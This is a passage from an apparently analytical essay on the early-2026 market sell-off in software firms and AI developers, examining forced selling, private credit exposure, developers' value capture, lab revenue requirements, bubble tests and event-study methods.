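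The funds' worst losses came on Wednesday 4 February, the day after the crash in legal publishers. Nell Mackenzie of Reuters, citing a Goldman note, reported that funds specialising in technology, media and telecoms lost as much as 2.78 per cent that day. The share portfolios of multi-strategy funds, which run many kinds of trades, lost 1.9 per cent in their worst day since the tariff scare of April 2025. Momentum trading, which means buying recent winners and betting against recent losers, had its worst day in three years, according to Wallstreetcn's *Hedge funds experienced their worst day in months this week* (2026).

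By then software companies were among the recent losers and chip companies among the recent winners, so the momentum losses probably had more to do with the 17 per cent fall in AMD's shares that day than with Anthropic's legal plug-in.

The formula also suggests that forced selling did not spread far. A two-to-one fund that lost 1.9 per cent of its own money would have to sell $1.90 of shares for every $100 of its own money it started with, or less than 1 per cent of its holdings. With more borrowing the proportion rises but stays below 1.9 per cent. Managers can choose to sell more than the rule requires, and hedge funds did cut their positions in individual American shares that Wednesday by the most since October, but Goldman called the reduction "relatively mild". American hedge funds that specialise in shares mostly made money over February as a whole, according to UBS (2026). They did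 much worse in October 2026, when Hedgeweek published *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*.

A lot of the selling in early February came from short sellers betting that prices would fall further, rather than from investors forced to raise cash. Stocktwits' *AI Fear Trade?* cites Goldman data showing that short selling of individual shares was the heaviest since 2016, and that short sales outnumbered purchases by about two to one between 30 January and 5 February.

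Over February as a whole, hedge funds bought a net $8 billion of shares, mostly in technology, according to Scheid (2026), which uses data from S&P Global. Other institutions sold a net $61 billion, the second-largest monthly total since the series began in 2022, and their sales were concentrated in software and financial companies. Hedgeweek reports that Goldman's hedge fund clients sold global shares in the week to 19 February at the fastest rate since April 2025, but they sold financial companies most.

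### Sector funds and trend followers

Sector funds also link the companies they hold. When investors withdraw money from the iShares software fund, it has to sell some of its shares in every company it holds. In early February, Microsoft made up 9.7 per cent of the fund and Oracle 7.4 per cent, according to *Beaten-Down Software ETF Approaches Key Support Level* (2026).

But investors had withdrawn only $326 million from the fund in 2026 by 5 February. Microsoft's portion was about $32 million, or 0.001 per cent of its market value. *Daily ETF Flows* (2026) shows that investors put in $828 million the next day, more than they put into any other exchange-traded fund. Small investors also made record net purchases of $176 million of the fund over the month to 9 February, according to Reuters' *Retail inflows into software stocks hit record despite AI-disruption worries* (2026).

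Trend-following funds trade by computer rules and sell after an index has fallen past set levels. Goldman estimated that they had sold $6.25 billion of American shares since the start of the year, Kollmeyer reports in *Here's why Goldman Sachs is warning of more selling for stocks*. It expected them to sell up to $80 billion more over the following month if the S&P 500 fell below 6,707. The index came within 1.5 per cent of that level on 5 February, but a rally the next day lifted it well above. It was still above 6,707 after the fall of 12 February, so the condition for the forecast selling had not been met.

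Heavy selling by trend followers should also have lowered prices across most of the market, because their American holdings were concentrated in the S&P 500 index itself. *Don't get comfortable with the global stock rally today* (Edwards, 2026) gives Deutsche Bank's figures for the week to 6 February. Software companies in the S&P 500 lost 7.75 per cent and the Magnificent 7 lost 4.66 per cent, their worst week since the previous April. But a version of the index that weights every company equally gained 2.13 per cent and reached a record, as investors moved their money from technology into other industries.

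Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke on 5 February, "We start with just selling off software, now we're selling everything." In his view, the selling "self-perpetuates" because a large enough fall creates momentum and leads others to sell. The Deutsche Bank figures support his claim about "everything" for technology shares, but not for the whole market.

Gold fell 3.2 per cent on 12 February as shares dropped. "The equity market decline has triggered gold liquidation to raise cash," said James Steel, an HSBC analyst quoted by City AM. Investors who need cash often sell whatever has gained most, and gold had reached record prices in January.

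However, gold was already unstable. It had plunged in late January along with silver, which lost nearly 30 per cent in one day. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) links that crash to news about the next head of the Federal Reserve. BIS (2026) adds that the crash was made worse by forced sales by trend followers, forced sales by funds that magnify daily price moves, and futures exchanges' demands for more collateral. Investors were also buying American government bonds around 12 February, which lowered the ten-year yield to 4.10 per cent, its lowest of the year. If they had been desperate for cash, they would probably have sold those bonds too.

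### Lenders to software firms

On 3 February the selling also reached companies that lend to software firms or own them. Easton and colleagues report that shares in the lender Blue Owl fell by as much as 13 per cent, and that the investment firms Ares, KKR and TPG each lost more than 10 per cent at one point. The falls can be explained without forced selling, because a software firm that loses customers has less money to repay its loans.

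Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks, had lent over $500 billion to subscription software firms by the end of 2025, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. That was 19 per cent of all their direct loans, according to BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026). Between October and February, shares in listed lenders with many software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than shares in lenders with few.

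Ford and Reinicke report that $17.7 billion of American technology companies' loans dropped to distressed prices over four weeks. Distressed usually means less than about 80 cents for each dollar owed. The four weeks began before Anthropic had released Cowork, let alone its legal tool. If these loans fell from full value to 80 cents on the dollar, their owners lost about $3.5 billion, while Microsoft's shareholders lost some $90 billion on 3 February alone. The loan losses were probably too small to force many investors to sell shares in Microsoft or Amazon.

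*AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) examines business development companies, American lenders that have to publish every loan they hold. At the end of 2025, less than 1 per cent of their software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for their other loans. That figure may understate the number of borrowers in trouble, because some can postpone interest by adding it to their debt. About 60 per cent of the software lending went to firms that borrowed from at least seven of these lenders, so one failure could hurt many lenders at once.

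Listed lenders of this kind are unlikely to be forced to sell assets. Their investors can sell their shares but can't withdraw money from the company, and the law limits how much the lenders can borrow. About a quarter of the software loans belong to unlisted lenders, which have to pay out investors who leave, usually up to 5 per cent of assets each quarter.

One fairly direct link connects these lenders to the listed developers. The developers finance some data centres through separate companies, which borrow from private credit funds and rent the buildings and equipment to the developers. If the funds lose money on software, they may charge more for data-centre loans or make fewer of them. This can hardly explain a 5 per cent fall in one day, because it would take months to raise the developers' costs and they could also raise money by selling bonds. Together with Oracle, they sold more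 than $100 billion of bonds in 2025.

### Other news in the same weeks

Several companies' shares fell for reasons of their own, which made the sell-off look broader than it was.

| News | Shares it can explain |
|---|---|
| Late January: Alphabet began to release Project Genie, which creates virtual worlds from text or images | Video-game companies |
| 3 February, evening: AMD's sales forecast left investors disappointed | AMD, and perhaps other chip suppliers, on 4 February |
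| 4 February, evening: the chip designer Arm forecast less revenue than analysts had expected | Arm, and its majority owner SoftBank, on 5 February |
| Before trading on 12 February: Cisco warned about the price of memory chips | Cisco, and perhaps other hardware makers that buy them, such as Apple |
| 13 February: inflation figures due, after a strong jobs report | Almost any share on 12 February, through expected interest rates |

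Apart from Project Genie, none of this was news about Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. Higher memory chip prices do affect these companies by making servers more expensive, but that would be another worry about the cost of AI.

Inflation could have affected all of them. The jobs report had made investors less confident that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, and they withdrew $1.42 billion from American share funds in the week to 11 February, according to Reuters' *US equity funds see outflows on rate-cut uncertainty, AI worries* (2026). Higher rates lower the present value of distant profits. But bond yields fell on 12 February, and they should have risen if fear of higher rates had caused that day's fall in shares. Some investors may still have sold in case inflation was higher than expected. Inflation was 2.4 per cent, slightly below the expected 2.5, and Reuters' *Global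 equity funds see biggest inflow in five weeks* (2026) covers the recovery that followed.

### Whether investors overreacted

Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage Jonestrading, did not think the selling needed a mechanical explanation. "I don't think it is an overreaction," he told Ford and Reinicke. He argued that people had talked for two years about how AI would change the world, and that investors had seen signs of it in practice in the past few weeks. If he is right, software shares had been too expensive, and they fell quickly because the evidence emerged over a short period.

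MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026), by contrast, found that investors had marked down the software industry with little distinction between companies, and that short-term forecasts of American software companies' earnings growth rose throughout February. Salesforce and ServiceNow had not missed their profit forecasts or said that they were losing customers because of AI. Olson thought many investors had used the plug-in as an opportunity to leave positions they were already nervous about.

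The forecasts are weak evidence against O'Rourke because they cover only the near future. Investors' failure to distinguish between companies is harder to defend, since RELX's shares fell by more than its entire legal business could explain.

Later prices offer a rough test, because a share that forced sales push below what investors think it is worth should recover once those sales stop. Software shares mostly did not recover. *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that on 26 February the S&P software index was still down more than 18 per cent for the year, even after rebounding over 4 per cent that week. Hedge funds were betting against the sector as heavily as they ever had, so short sellers were not rushing to take their profits.

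Microsoft had regained almost all of its 5 February loss by the close on 9 February, and the general rally accounts for only about half of that recovery. Temporary selling pressure is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the 5 February fall. It doesn't explain the much larger fall of 29 January, which Microsoft had not recovered by mid-February. O'Rourke's argument doesn't explain that fall either, because he was defending the sale of companies that AI might displace, and Microsoft fell that day after publishing its own results.

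## Whether AI can be too powerful and unprofitable at once

Forced selling can explain falls that soon reverse, but many of February's did not. Investors seem to have decided that both the threatened firms and the listed developers were worth less. Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management arm, said investors feared both that AI would destroy other companies and that it would not repay the companies building it. Wittenstein and Vlastelica quote her as saying that "those two things can't be true at the same time".

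Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, had made the same objection on 3 February. He argued that either AI earns so little that developers have to stop spending, or it is so useful that companies abandon their old software, but "both outcomes cannot occur at once" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense, BofA says*). Romero (2026) argues in *The Stock Market Has No Idea What’s Coming* that if the spending is a waste, software firms are probably safer than investors think.

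Arya was defending chip suppliers, and the objection is fairly strong for them because they get paid whether or not the buyer makes a profit. It is weaker for listed developers, which buy the processors and recover the cost only if customers pay enough. Their AI can therefore work very well without making them much money.

Two fears can also lower share prices without both coming true, because a price depends on how likely investors think each outcome is. Suppose investors think AI might be moderately useful, which would suit both software firms and developers. They also think it might be so strong that it ruins software firms, or so weak that it ruins developers. Each group is worth 100 if it survives and nothing if it is ruined. If the moderate outcome has a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each, both groups are worth 80. If investors change these chances to 40, 30 and 30,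 both fall to 70.

Lichtenberg's answer to Arya, that investors were repricing risk under uncertainty, works roughly like this. But for it to hold, something must have made both extremes more likely in the same fortnight. Anthropic's plug-ins could have made a future with strong AI more likely, but they should have made one with weak AI less likely.

### One developer and one threatened firm

A single piece of news can lower both prices if it makes powerful AI more likely but leaves its developers with a smaller share of the gains. Economists call the part that a company keeps as profit its value capture. In a simple example,

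developer's value = p × s × G − C

threatened firm's value = (1 − p) × V

The probability of powerful AI is *p*, and the total gain from it is *G*, which includes both what AI companies earn and what customers save. The developer keeps a share *s* of the gain, and pays costs *C* whether or not powerful AI arrives. The threatened firm is worth *V* if powerful AI doesn't arrive and nothing if it does. In this example, *G* is 1,000 and *V* is 200.

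| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of powerful AI | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected gains for everyone | 300 | 500 |
| Developer's share of the gains | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Developer's expected gains | 150 | 125 |
| Developer's costs | 60 | 60 |
| **Developer's value** | **90** | **65** |
| **Threatened firm's value** | **140** | **100** |

Both companies lose a little over a quarter of their value, although the expected gains from AI rise by two-thirds. The part of those gains that goes to customers and other companies rises from 150 to 375.

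After the news, the developer is worth 500*s* − 60, where *s* is its new share. This is less than the 90 it was worth before if *s* is below 0.3. If it kept its old share of 0.5, it would be worth 190, more than twice as much as before. If it also had to raise its spending from 60 to 100 to keep up with rivals, it would lose value if its new share was below 0.38.

This proves that Wang's two fears are compatible, but not that investors reasoned this way. The legal publishers fell by about 15 per cent on 3 February, which in the example corresponds to a rise in *p* from 0.3 to about 0.4. The developer then loses only if its share drops from 0.5 to below 0.37, so investors would have had to cut their estimate of that share by about a quarter in one day. One add-on seems weak evidence for so large a cut, although a product that anyone can copy does give some reason to expect low prices.

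The example also leaves out the advertising, shopping and older cloud businesses that bring in most of the listed developers' money. If AI accounts for a fifth of a company's value, a 28 per cent fall in the value of that part lowers its share price by less than 6 per cent.

### Competition and value capture

A developer's share of the gains can shrink if several companies offer AI of similar quality and cut prices to win customers. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. According to Du, the trend changed in May 2024, and competition rather than technical progress drove the decline after that.

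Prices of the best models did not fall steadily, though. Models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that many customers keep paying several times the price of freely downloadable models, partly because switching is costly. The competition argument is therefore more convincing for routine work, such as sorting non-disclosure agreements, than for work that only the best models can do.

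Profits can also go to companies that control something the AI developer needs. Peterson cites the fees that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude, about 16 per cent of those sales in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet collect these fees, which weakens the argument as it applies to them. If competition between models lowers prices, they may earn more from cloud services even as they earn less from their own models.

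AI developers may still have to spend heavily just to avoid losing customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) calls this defensive spending and notes that it can destroy value even when it's necessary. A company that builds a data centre to keep its existing customers may earn no more than before, leaving its shareholders poorer by the cost of the data centre.

### The revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need

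Peterson estimates how much the two largest private labs would have to earn to justify what investors paid for their shares. He takes the valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May, and finds the revenue in year ten that would make future cash worth that much today:

price = sum over years 1 to 10 of Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) / ((r − g) × (1 + r)¹⁰)

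*R* is revenue, *m* is the cash margin (the fraction of revenue left as free cash flow), *r* is the return investors want and *g* is growth after year ten. He sets *g* at 2 per cent. Revenue starts at $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and grows at a constant rate. The margin rises steadily from −10 per cent to the level in the table.

| Assumptions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
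|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent return, 25 per cent margin (main case) | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15 per cent return, 40 per cent margin | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10 per cent return, 25 per cent margin | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10 per cent return, 40 per cent margin | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |
| Main case, but no positive cash flow until year seven | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $3.07 trillion |
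| Main case, but half as much value after year ten | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |

In the main case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49 per cent a year for ten years, and Anthropic's by 41 per cent. Even in the easiest case, they have to grow by 31 and 23 per cent a year. If the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies have to collect between 15 and 56 per cent of it. If it spends $2 trillion, the main case is impossible, because they would need 140 per cent of that spending.

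Subscriptions would provide only a small part of the revenue OpenAI would need. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year. In February 2026 OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscriptions and 9 million business seats. In the easiest case it would still need about $295 billion from customers who pay by usage. Peterson's calculations exclude money OpenAI could earn from advertising or from royalties on drugs that its models help to discover.

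So AI could take over much of the work that people now do with legal and office software, bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and still disappoint investors who bought at these prices. Competition makes this more likely. If it held OpenAI's margin to 25 per cent instead of 40, the company would need about two-thirds more revenue to give investors a 15 per cent return.

The range of results is too wide to show that the labs were overpriced, and Peterson doesn't claim that they were. The valuations also date from after the February sell-off, and Anthropic's has risen since. At hypothetical valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the combined requirement is between $1.41 trillion and $5.37 trillion. Listed developers are safer because they already earn large profits from other businesses.

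### Disruption that arrives before profits

AI could also ruin software firms years before its developers make a profit. Bobby Ocampo of the investment firm Blueprint Equity told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that the industry was still in a "landgrab", in which companies aren't meant to be very profitable in the near term. Wang and Chen describe a similar delay among customers, who have to reorganise their work and retrain staff before a new technology makes them more productive.

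Delay lowers a share price less than one might expect, because the price includes cash expected in later years. If the probability of powerful AI rises to 0.5 and the developer in the example keeps its old share of the gains, its expected gains rise from 150 to 250. For investors who want a return of 10 per cent a year, the developer would be worth less than before only if the news also delayed those gains by more than five years.

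Peterson's table also suggests that developers' long-run profitability matters much more than when profits begin, unless they run out of money first. Delaying the first positive cash flow to year seven raises the revenue the labs need by about a tenth, whereas halving the value of the cash after year ten raises it by more than 60 per cent.

The wait for AI developers' profits probably made investors less patient with spending plans, but on its own it's a poor explanation for why shares in both the developers and the threatened firms fell. The threatened firms were not losing customers in February. Investors sold their shares because of what might happen later, and the developers' profits might arrive just as soon.

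### Risk that investors can't spread

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) argues that good news about a technology could lower share prices even if nobody expects smaller profits. At first only a few small companies use the technology, so an investor who owns many other shares would lose little if it disappointed, and doesn't ask for a higher return to bear that risk. As the technology proves itself, the rest of the economy becomes more likely to adopt it. A later disappointment would then hurt nearly every company at once, and owning many different shares would no longer protect the investor. Investors therefore want a higher return, which lowers share prices.

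In the earlier example of a $100 share, suppose AI raises next year's cash from $5 to $5.50 but investors want a return of 10 per cent instead of 9. The price still falls, to 5.50/(0.10 − 0.04), or about $92.

In the model, shares in companies that use the old technology decline slowly from the start relative to the companies' assets. Shares in companies that use the new technology rise at first, because better profits outweigh the higher risk, and later fall further than shares in the old-technology companies. This rise and fall looks like a bubble, even though nobody has made a mistake. Pástor and Veronesi found similar patterns in American railway shares before 1857 and internet shares before 2002.

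At first sight this fits February well, since threatened firms and developers both fell. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that the bubble comes from an unrealistic assumption. In the simpler version of the model, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. They show that the most adoption can lower the price of a new-technology share is given by

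ln(price if adoption never happens) − ln(price if it happens now) = γ × A² × σ²

where γ is how strongly investors dislike risk, σ is their uncertainty about the technology's productivity, and *A* is larger the more time remains. Shortly before the fixed date, a little good news can change adoption from "never" to "now", so the price drops by most of this amount almost at once. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk increases gradually and growing profits outweigh it. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of settings and found no price bubble in any of them. They could produce one only with settings they consider implausible.

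They also looked for share prices falling while profits rose, as the theory requires. Dotcom companies' profitability dropped as their shares collapsed, and AI companies' profits and share prices rose together up to December 2025. February 2026 comes closer, because developers' shares fell while their profits were growing. However, the theory fits the February evidence worst of the explanations considered here, because a risk that threatens the whole economy should lower most share prices, and most did not fall in early February.

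### Whether a bubble was deflating

Journalists disagreed about which fear was driving the market. Ford and Reinicke wrote for Bloomberg on 5 February that fears of a bubble had triggered many earlier routs but not this one. Investors were worried instead that AI would supplant other companies' businesses. Eight days later, City AM ran an article with a headline about revived fears of an AI bubble.

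The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different shares and dates. Ford and Reinicke wrote mainly about software firms, before Amazon announced its $200 billion plan. City AM wrote after that announcement and after UBS's downgrade, and it included Amazon and Meta. City AM gives no measure, such as share prices relative to profits, of whether the shares were too expensive. Its evidence shows that investors were nervous about spending, which they could have been even if there was no bubble.

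The developer example shows why the dispute is hard to settle, because the price falls by the same amount whether or not there was a bubble. The developer's value falls from 90 to 65 because investors cut its expected share of the gains from 0.5 to 0.25. If they had good reason to expect 0.5 until the news came, there was no bubble. If they should have foreseen the competition, the developer was worth only 0.3 × 0.25 × 1,000 − 60, or 15, before the news, and the other 75 of its price was a bubble.

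An analyst may also find a share too expensive because they have forecast too little cash. As of May 2026, Wang and Chen judged that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They were more worried about highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects than about the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure.

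Statistical tests can look for a bubble without forecasting cash flows, by checking whether a price's growth feeds on itself. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) in effect estimates a number δ that links each day's price to the previous day's. If δ is 1, the price wanders without a pattern, and if it is clearly above 1, growth is explosive. The test allows for periods when prices swing more than usual, which could otherwise cause false alarms. It finds no sustained explosive period for Microsoft or Amazon, a short one for Meta, and one for Alphabet that began in October 2025 and had not ended when the data stopped. In the Nasdaq index, the test detects the dotcom bubble of the 1990s but nothing similar between 2020 and 2026.

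Microsoft and Amazon fell much more than Alphabet between 28 January and 13 February, the opposite of what one would expect if a bubble in these shares was deflating. But the test can't prove that a price was reasonable, because a share can be too expensive without having risen explosively. Alphabet's rise may also have reflected its fast-growing cloud business.

### The comparison with 2000

Henry Allen of Deutsche Bank thought the selloff resembled the end of the dotcom boom (Pringle, 2026, *Software selloff giving you déjà vu?*). According to his figures from 6 February, software shares in the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 30 per cent from their October peak, but the whole index was only 2.6 per cent below its record because investors had moved into energy, materials and consumer staples. In 2000, technology shares also fell from March while health care and utilities rose, and in September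 the S&P 500 came within one percentage point of its record. But it ended the year down more than 10 per cent.

This comparison is a good reason not to be reassured by a steady index, but it doesn't show that AI shares were in a bubble. In 2000, investors sold the internet companies they had expected to succeed, whereas many of the worst falls in February 2026 were among companies they expected AI to harm. The Nasdaq composite also reached a new record in October 2026.

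In October 2025, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs had pointed out another difference. Companies with no revenue had some of the most extreme valuations in 1999, while most of today's largest technology companies produced a lot of free cash flow. That difference had narrowed by February, as capital spending took up more of the technology companies' cash.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) thought the market had "elements of both a bubble and a crash at once". He began working at an investment bank in 1999, and remembered the same bad news lowering the same shares by 10 or 15 per cent twice, six weeks apart, although the first fall should already have accounted for it. If investors behaved like this in February, some of the losses reflected neither a bubble nor a sensible change in expected profits.

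### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

A deflating bubble would mean that investors had overestimated the total profits from AI. Profits may instead have been moving between firms, in which case the total could be as large as investors thought but go to different companies. The two explanations lead to different expectations about other companies and later results.

| Evidence | If a bubble was deflating | If profits were moving between firms | What happened |
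|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of other AI companies | Most fall together | Some rise as others fall | Memory makers gained, while AMD and Nvidia fell in early February |
| Customers' spending on AI | Falls short of expectations | Keeps growing quickly | Cloud growth accelerated through September |
| Profits from AI services | Weak at most developers | Strong at some, weak at others | Amazon's cloud profit rose, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled by May |
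| Long-term profit forecasts | Fall for the industry as a whole | Fall for losers and rise for winners | Analysts mostly forecast only the next year or two |

Memory makers' shares rose, according to Wealth Professional's *AI’s big spenders stumble as “picks and shovels” quietly win*, which relays a Reuters report that hardware suppliers were the most consistent winners. These gains fit profits moving to hardware suppliers better than a general loss of faith in AI. But shortages were also raising memory chip prices, so memory makers could have gained even if investors doubted that the data centres would pay off.

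UBS noted that investors were rewarding AI spending only where revenue was growing strongly, and that software companies' price-to-earnings ratios had fallen sharply. These ratios fall when a bubble deflates, but they also fall when investors expect AI to take a firm's customers after the period that analysts' forecasts cover, so the drop doesn't favour either explanation.

Spending and profits are more informative. The results up to September suggest that demand for AI was real and that the cloud companies were keeping a good part of the money. This is evidence against a bubble based on imaginary demand, although share prices could still have been too high for the profits that followed. The market looked more like a deflating bubble in the autumn, when chip suppliers' shares fell along with those of several developers.

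Profits could also shift from both groups to customers, as in the competition argument. Customers would use much more AI without paying much more for it. In data from the cloud platform Vercel, which Peterson cites, the number of tokens that customers bought from OpenAI nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the tokens' value at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent. One month on one platform is not much evidence, and some customers may have switched to OpenAI's cheaper models. If the same thing happened across the industry for several years, law firms and other users of AI would gain at the expense of both Thomson Reuters and Microsoft.

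## What studies of AI releases show

Comparing a share's fall with the market's fall on the same day is a rough way to judge the effect of news. Event studies are more careful, because they estimate how the share would have moved without the news. No study seems to have examined 3 February 2026 on its own, but researchers have studied how shares reacted to other AI releases, including two later that month. Their results give some idea of which AI news hurts which companies.

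### How an event study works

The researcher takes a period that ends before the news and measures how the share usually moves with a benchmark, such as the S&P 500. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses roughly 100 trading days, ending 20 days before the event. This gives two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the benchmark doesn't move, and beta (β) is how many per cent the share moves for each 1 per cent move in the benchmark. The abnormal return on day *t* is then

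ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + β × Mₜ)

where *R* is the share's return and *M* is the benchmark's. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

On 3 February, for example, Microsoft fell 2.9 per cent while the S&P 500 fell 0.8 per cent. With an assumed alpha of zero and beta of 1.1, Microsoft's expected fall was about 0.9 per cent. Its abnormal return was therefore −2.0 per cent, or about $60 billion of market value. The alpha and beta are illustrative, but other plausible values give a similar answer because the index moved so little.

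Microsoft's −2.0 per cent should be judged against how much its shares move on days without news. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns is 1.2 per cent (again an assumption), a move at least this large in either direction happens on about one trading day in ten. Thomson Reuters' fall of 16 per cent would stand out against any reasonable estimate of its usual volatility. BIS found that the volatility of individual shares rose more sharply than the index's around this time, so using a standard deviation from the quieter months of 2025 would make February's moves look more significant than they were.

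The choice of benchmark can change the answer completely.

| Benchmark | Its return on 3 February | Assumed beta | Microsoft's expected return | Microsoft's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.8 per cent | 1.1 | −0.9 per cent | −2.0 per cent |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.6 per cent | 1.0 | −1.6 per cent | −1.3 per cent |
| iShares software fund | −4.6 per cent | 0.7 | −3.2 per cent | +0.3 per cent |

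Measured against the software fund, Microsoft's abnormal return is positive for any beta above 0.63. Microsoft did worse than American companies in general that day, but no worse than expected of a software company. A study that used only the software benchmark would therefore exclude any harm from the plug-in that Microsoft shared with the rest of its industry.

### Which days to count

Investors reacted late to the plug-ins, so a study centred on the release date, Friday 30 January, would be badly misleading. Researchers often use a window of three trading days, from the day before an event to the day after, which here runs from 29 January to 2 February. That window includes Microsoft's and Meta's large moves after their results but leaves out the legal sell-off entirely. A careless study would attribute Microsoft's 12 per cent fall over those three days to the plug-ins.

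Centring the window on 3 February helps only if the window is short. A seven-day window would run from 29 January to 6 February and include the reactions to all four listed developers' results. A two-day window of 3 and 4 February avoids them, since Alphabet reported after the market closed on the 4th. Assuming a beta of 1.1 for all four, the cumulative abnormal returns against the S&P 500 over those two days are about −0.8 per cent for Microsoft, −1.8 for Alphabet, −2.6 for Amazon and −4.0 for Meta. Microsoft, which had the most office software to lose, did worst of the four on the first day but best over the two days together. The two-day window still includes the reaction to AMD's disappointing forecast, published on the evening of the 3rd.

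Some of the news had come out earlier. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reports that Cowork itself was already lowering software shares by 18 January, so a study of price changes on 3 February would miss that decline.

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Thursday 5 February. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reports that the model could do analyses of company data and filings that might take a person days, and that shares in financial-services companies fell. The release is another possible reason for Microsoft's 5 per cent fall that day, though it explains Amazon's similar fall less well. Daily prices can't separate its effect from that of Alphabet's spending plan, but minute-by-minute prices might, because Alphabet had announced its plan the evening before.

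### A benchmark that contains developers

Gong studied other news from Anthropic in the same month. The company had promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks and insurers still use. Gong sorted 31 firms into three groups and calculated their average cumulative abnormal returns.

| Group | Firms | 23 to 25 February | 24 and 25 February |
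|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors that maintain or replace old systems, such as IBM, Accenture and Oracle | 8 | −6.39 per cent | −0.92 per cent |
| Banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on old systems | 16 | −2.61 per cent | +0.26 per cent |
| Benchmark group: Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Gong dates the event to 24 February, but the difference between the two columns shows that about 5.5 points of the vendors' 6.4-point loss came on 23 February. The rest may have had little to do with COBOL. On the 24th Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce and Intuit, among others, and software shares jumped. Both companies are in the benchmark group, so the vendors would have looked worse against it that day even if their own shares had not moved.

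The zeros in the last row result from how Gong's benchmark is built and are not a finding. The benchmark return, M, is the plain average of the seven firms' returns, so across those firms alpha averages 0 and beta averages 1. The average abnormal return is therefore M − (0 + 1 × M), which is always 0. The row would look the same if all seven firms had lost or gained 5 per cent.

The benchmark group also mixes two listed developers, Microsoft and Amazon, with software firms that investors thought AI might replace. The study measures how much worse the vendors did than this group, so it can't show whether developers fell, and Gong doesn't give separate results for the two. The study leaves out 3 February because the estimation period for this event ends in late January and the widest event window begins on 19 February.

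The study can test whether investors distinguished between companies that sell a service and companies that buy it. They seem to have done so, though the evidence is weak. After Gong adjusted for how often each firm's filings mentioned old systems, the vendors had lost 2.6 points more than the benchmark firms, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of mentions made no clear difference. The uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors indicate, because the eight companies are in similar businesses and reacted to the same news on the same day, so they aren't eight independent observations.

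Banks also did worse than the benchmark on 23 February, which is odd because cheaper modernisation should help them. Other news may have lowered financial shares that day, or investors may have sold without working out who would benefit.

The vendors had already lost 2.22 per cent relative to the benchmark around 27 January, when Anthropic held a webinar about using Claude Code in service companies. It released the plug-ins three days later. If the webinar caused the loss, investors were reacting to fairly minor announcements from Anthropic before the legal tool came out.

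Several events overlapped on or around Gong's last date, 5 March. Anthropic published a study of AI and jobs that day, which MSCI found fairly reassuring. Even in the most exposed occupations, automated use covered only about a third of the tasks that AI could do, and unemployment in those occupations had not risen since late 2022. The banks, insurers and payment companies nevertheless lost 3.06 per cent relative to the benchmark. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same day, and a new conflict in the Middle East was disturbing markets that week. Either seems at least as likely as the jobs study to have caused the losses.

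### Firms whose shares move with AI use

Borri and colleagues ask a broader question, which is whether some companies' shares tend to rise when people use more AI. They have data on 380 trillion tokens that customers bought between January 2024 and April 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models. They combine the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into a single index of AI use. They then estimate each company's exposure from its returns over the latest 13 weeks:

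Rₜ = α + β_AI × Aₜ + β_M × Mₜ + eₜ

Here *A* is the growth in AI use, *M* is the return on the whole market, and *e* is the part of the share's return that neither explains. The share's exposure to growth in AI use is β_AI. Each week the researchers rank about 3,400 American companies by this exposure and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

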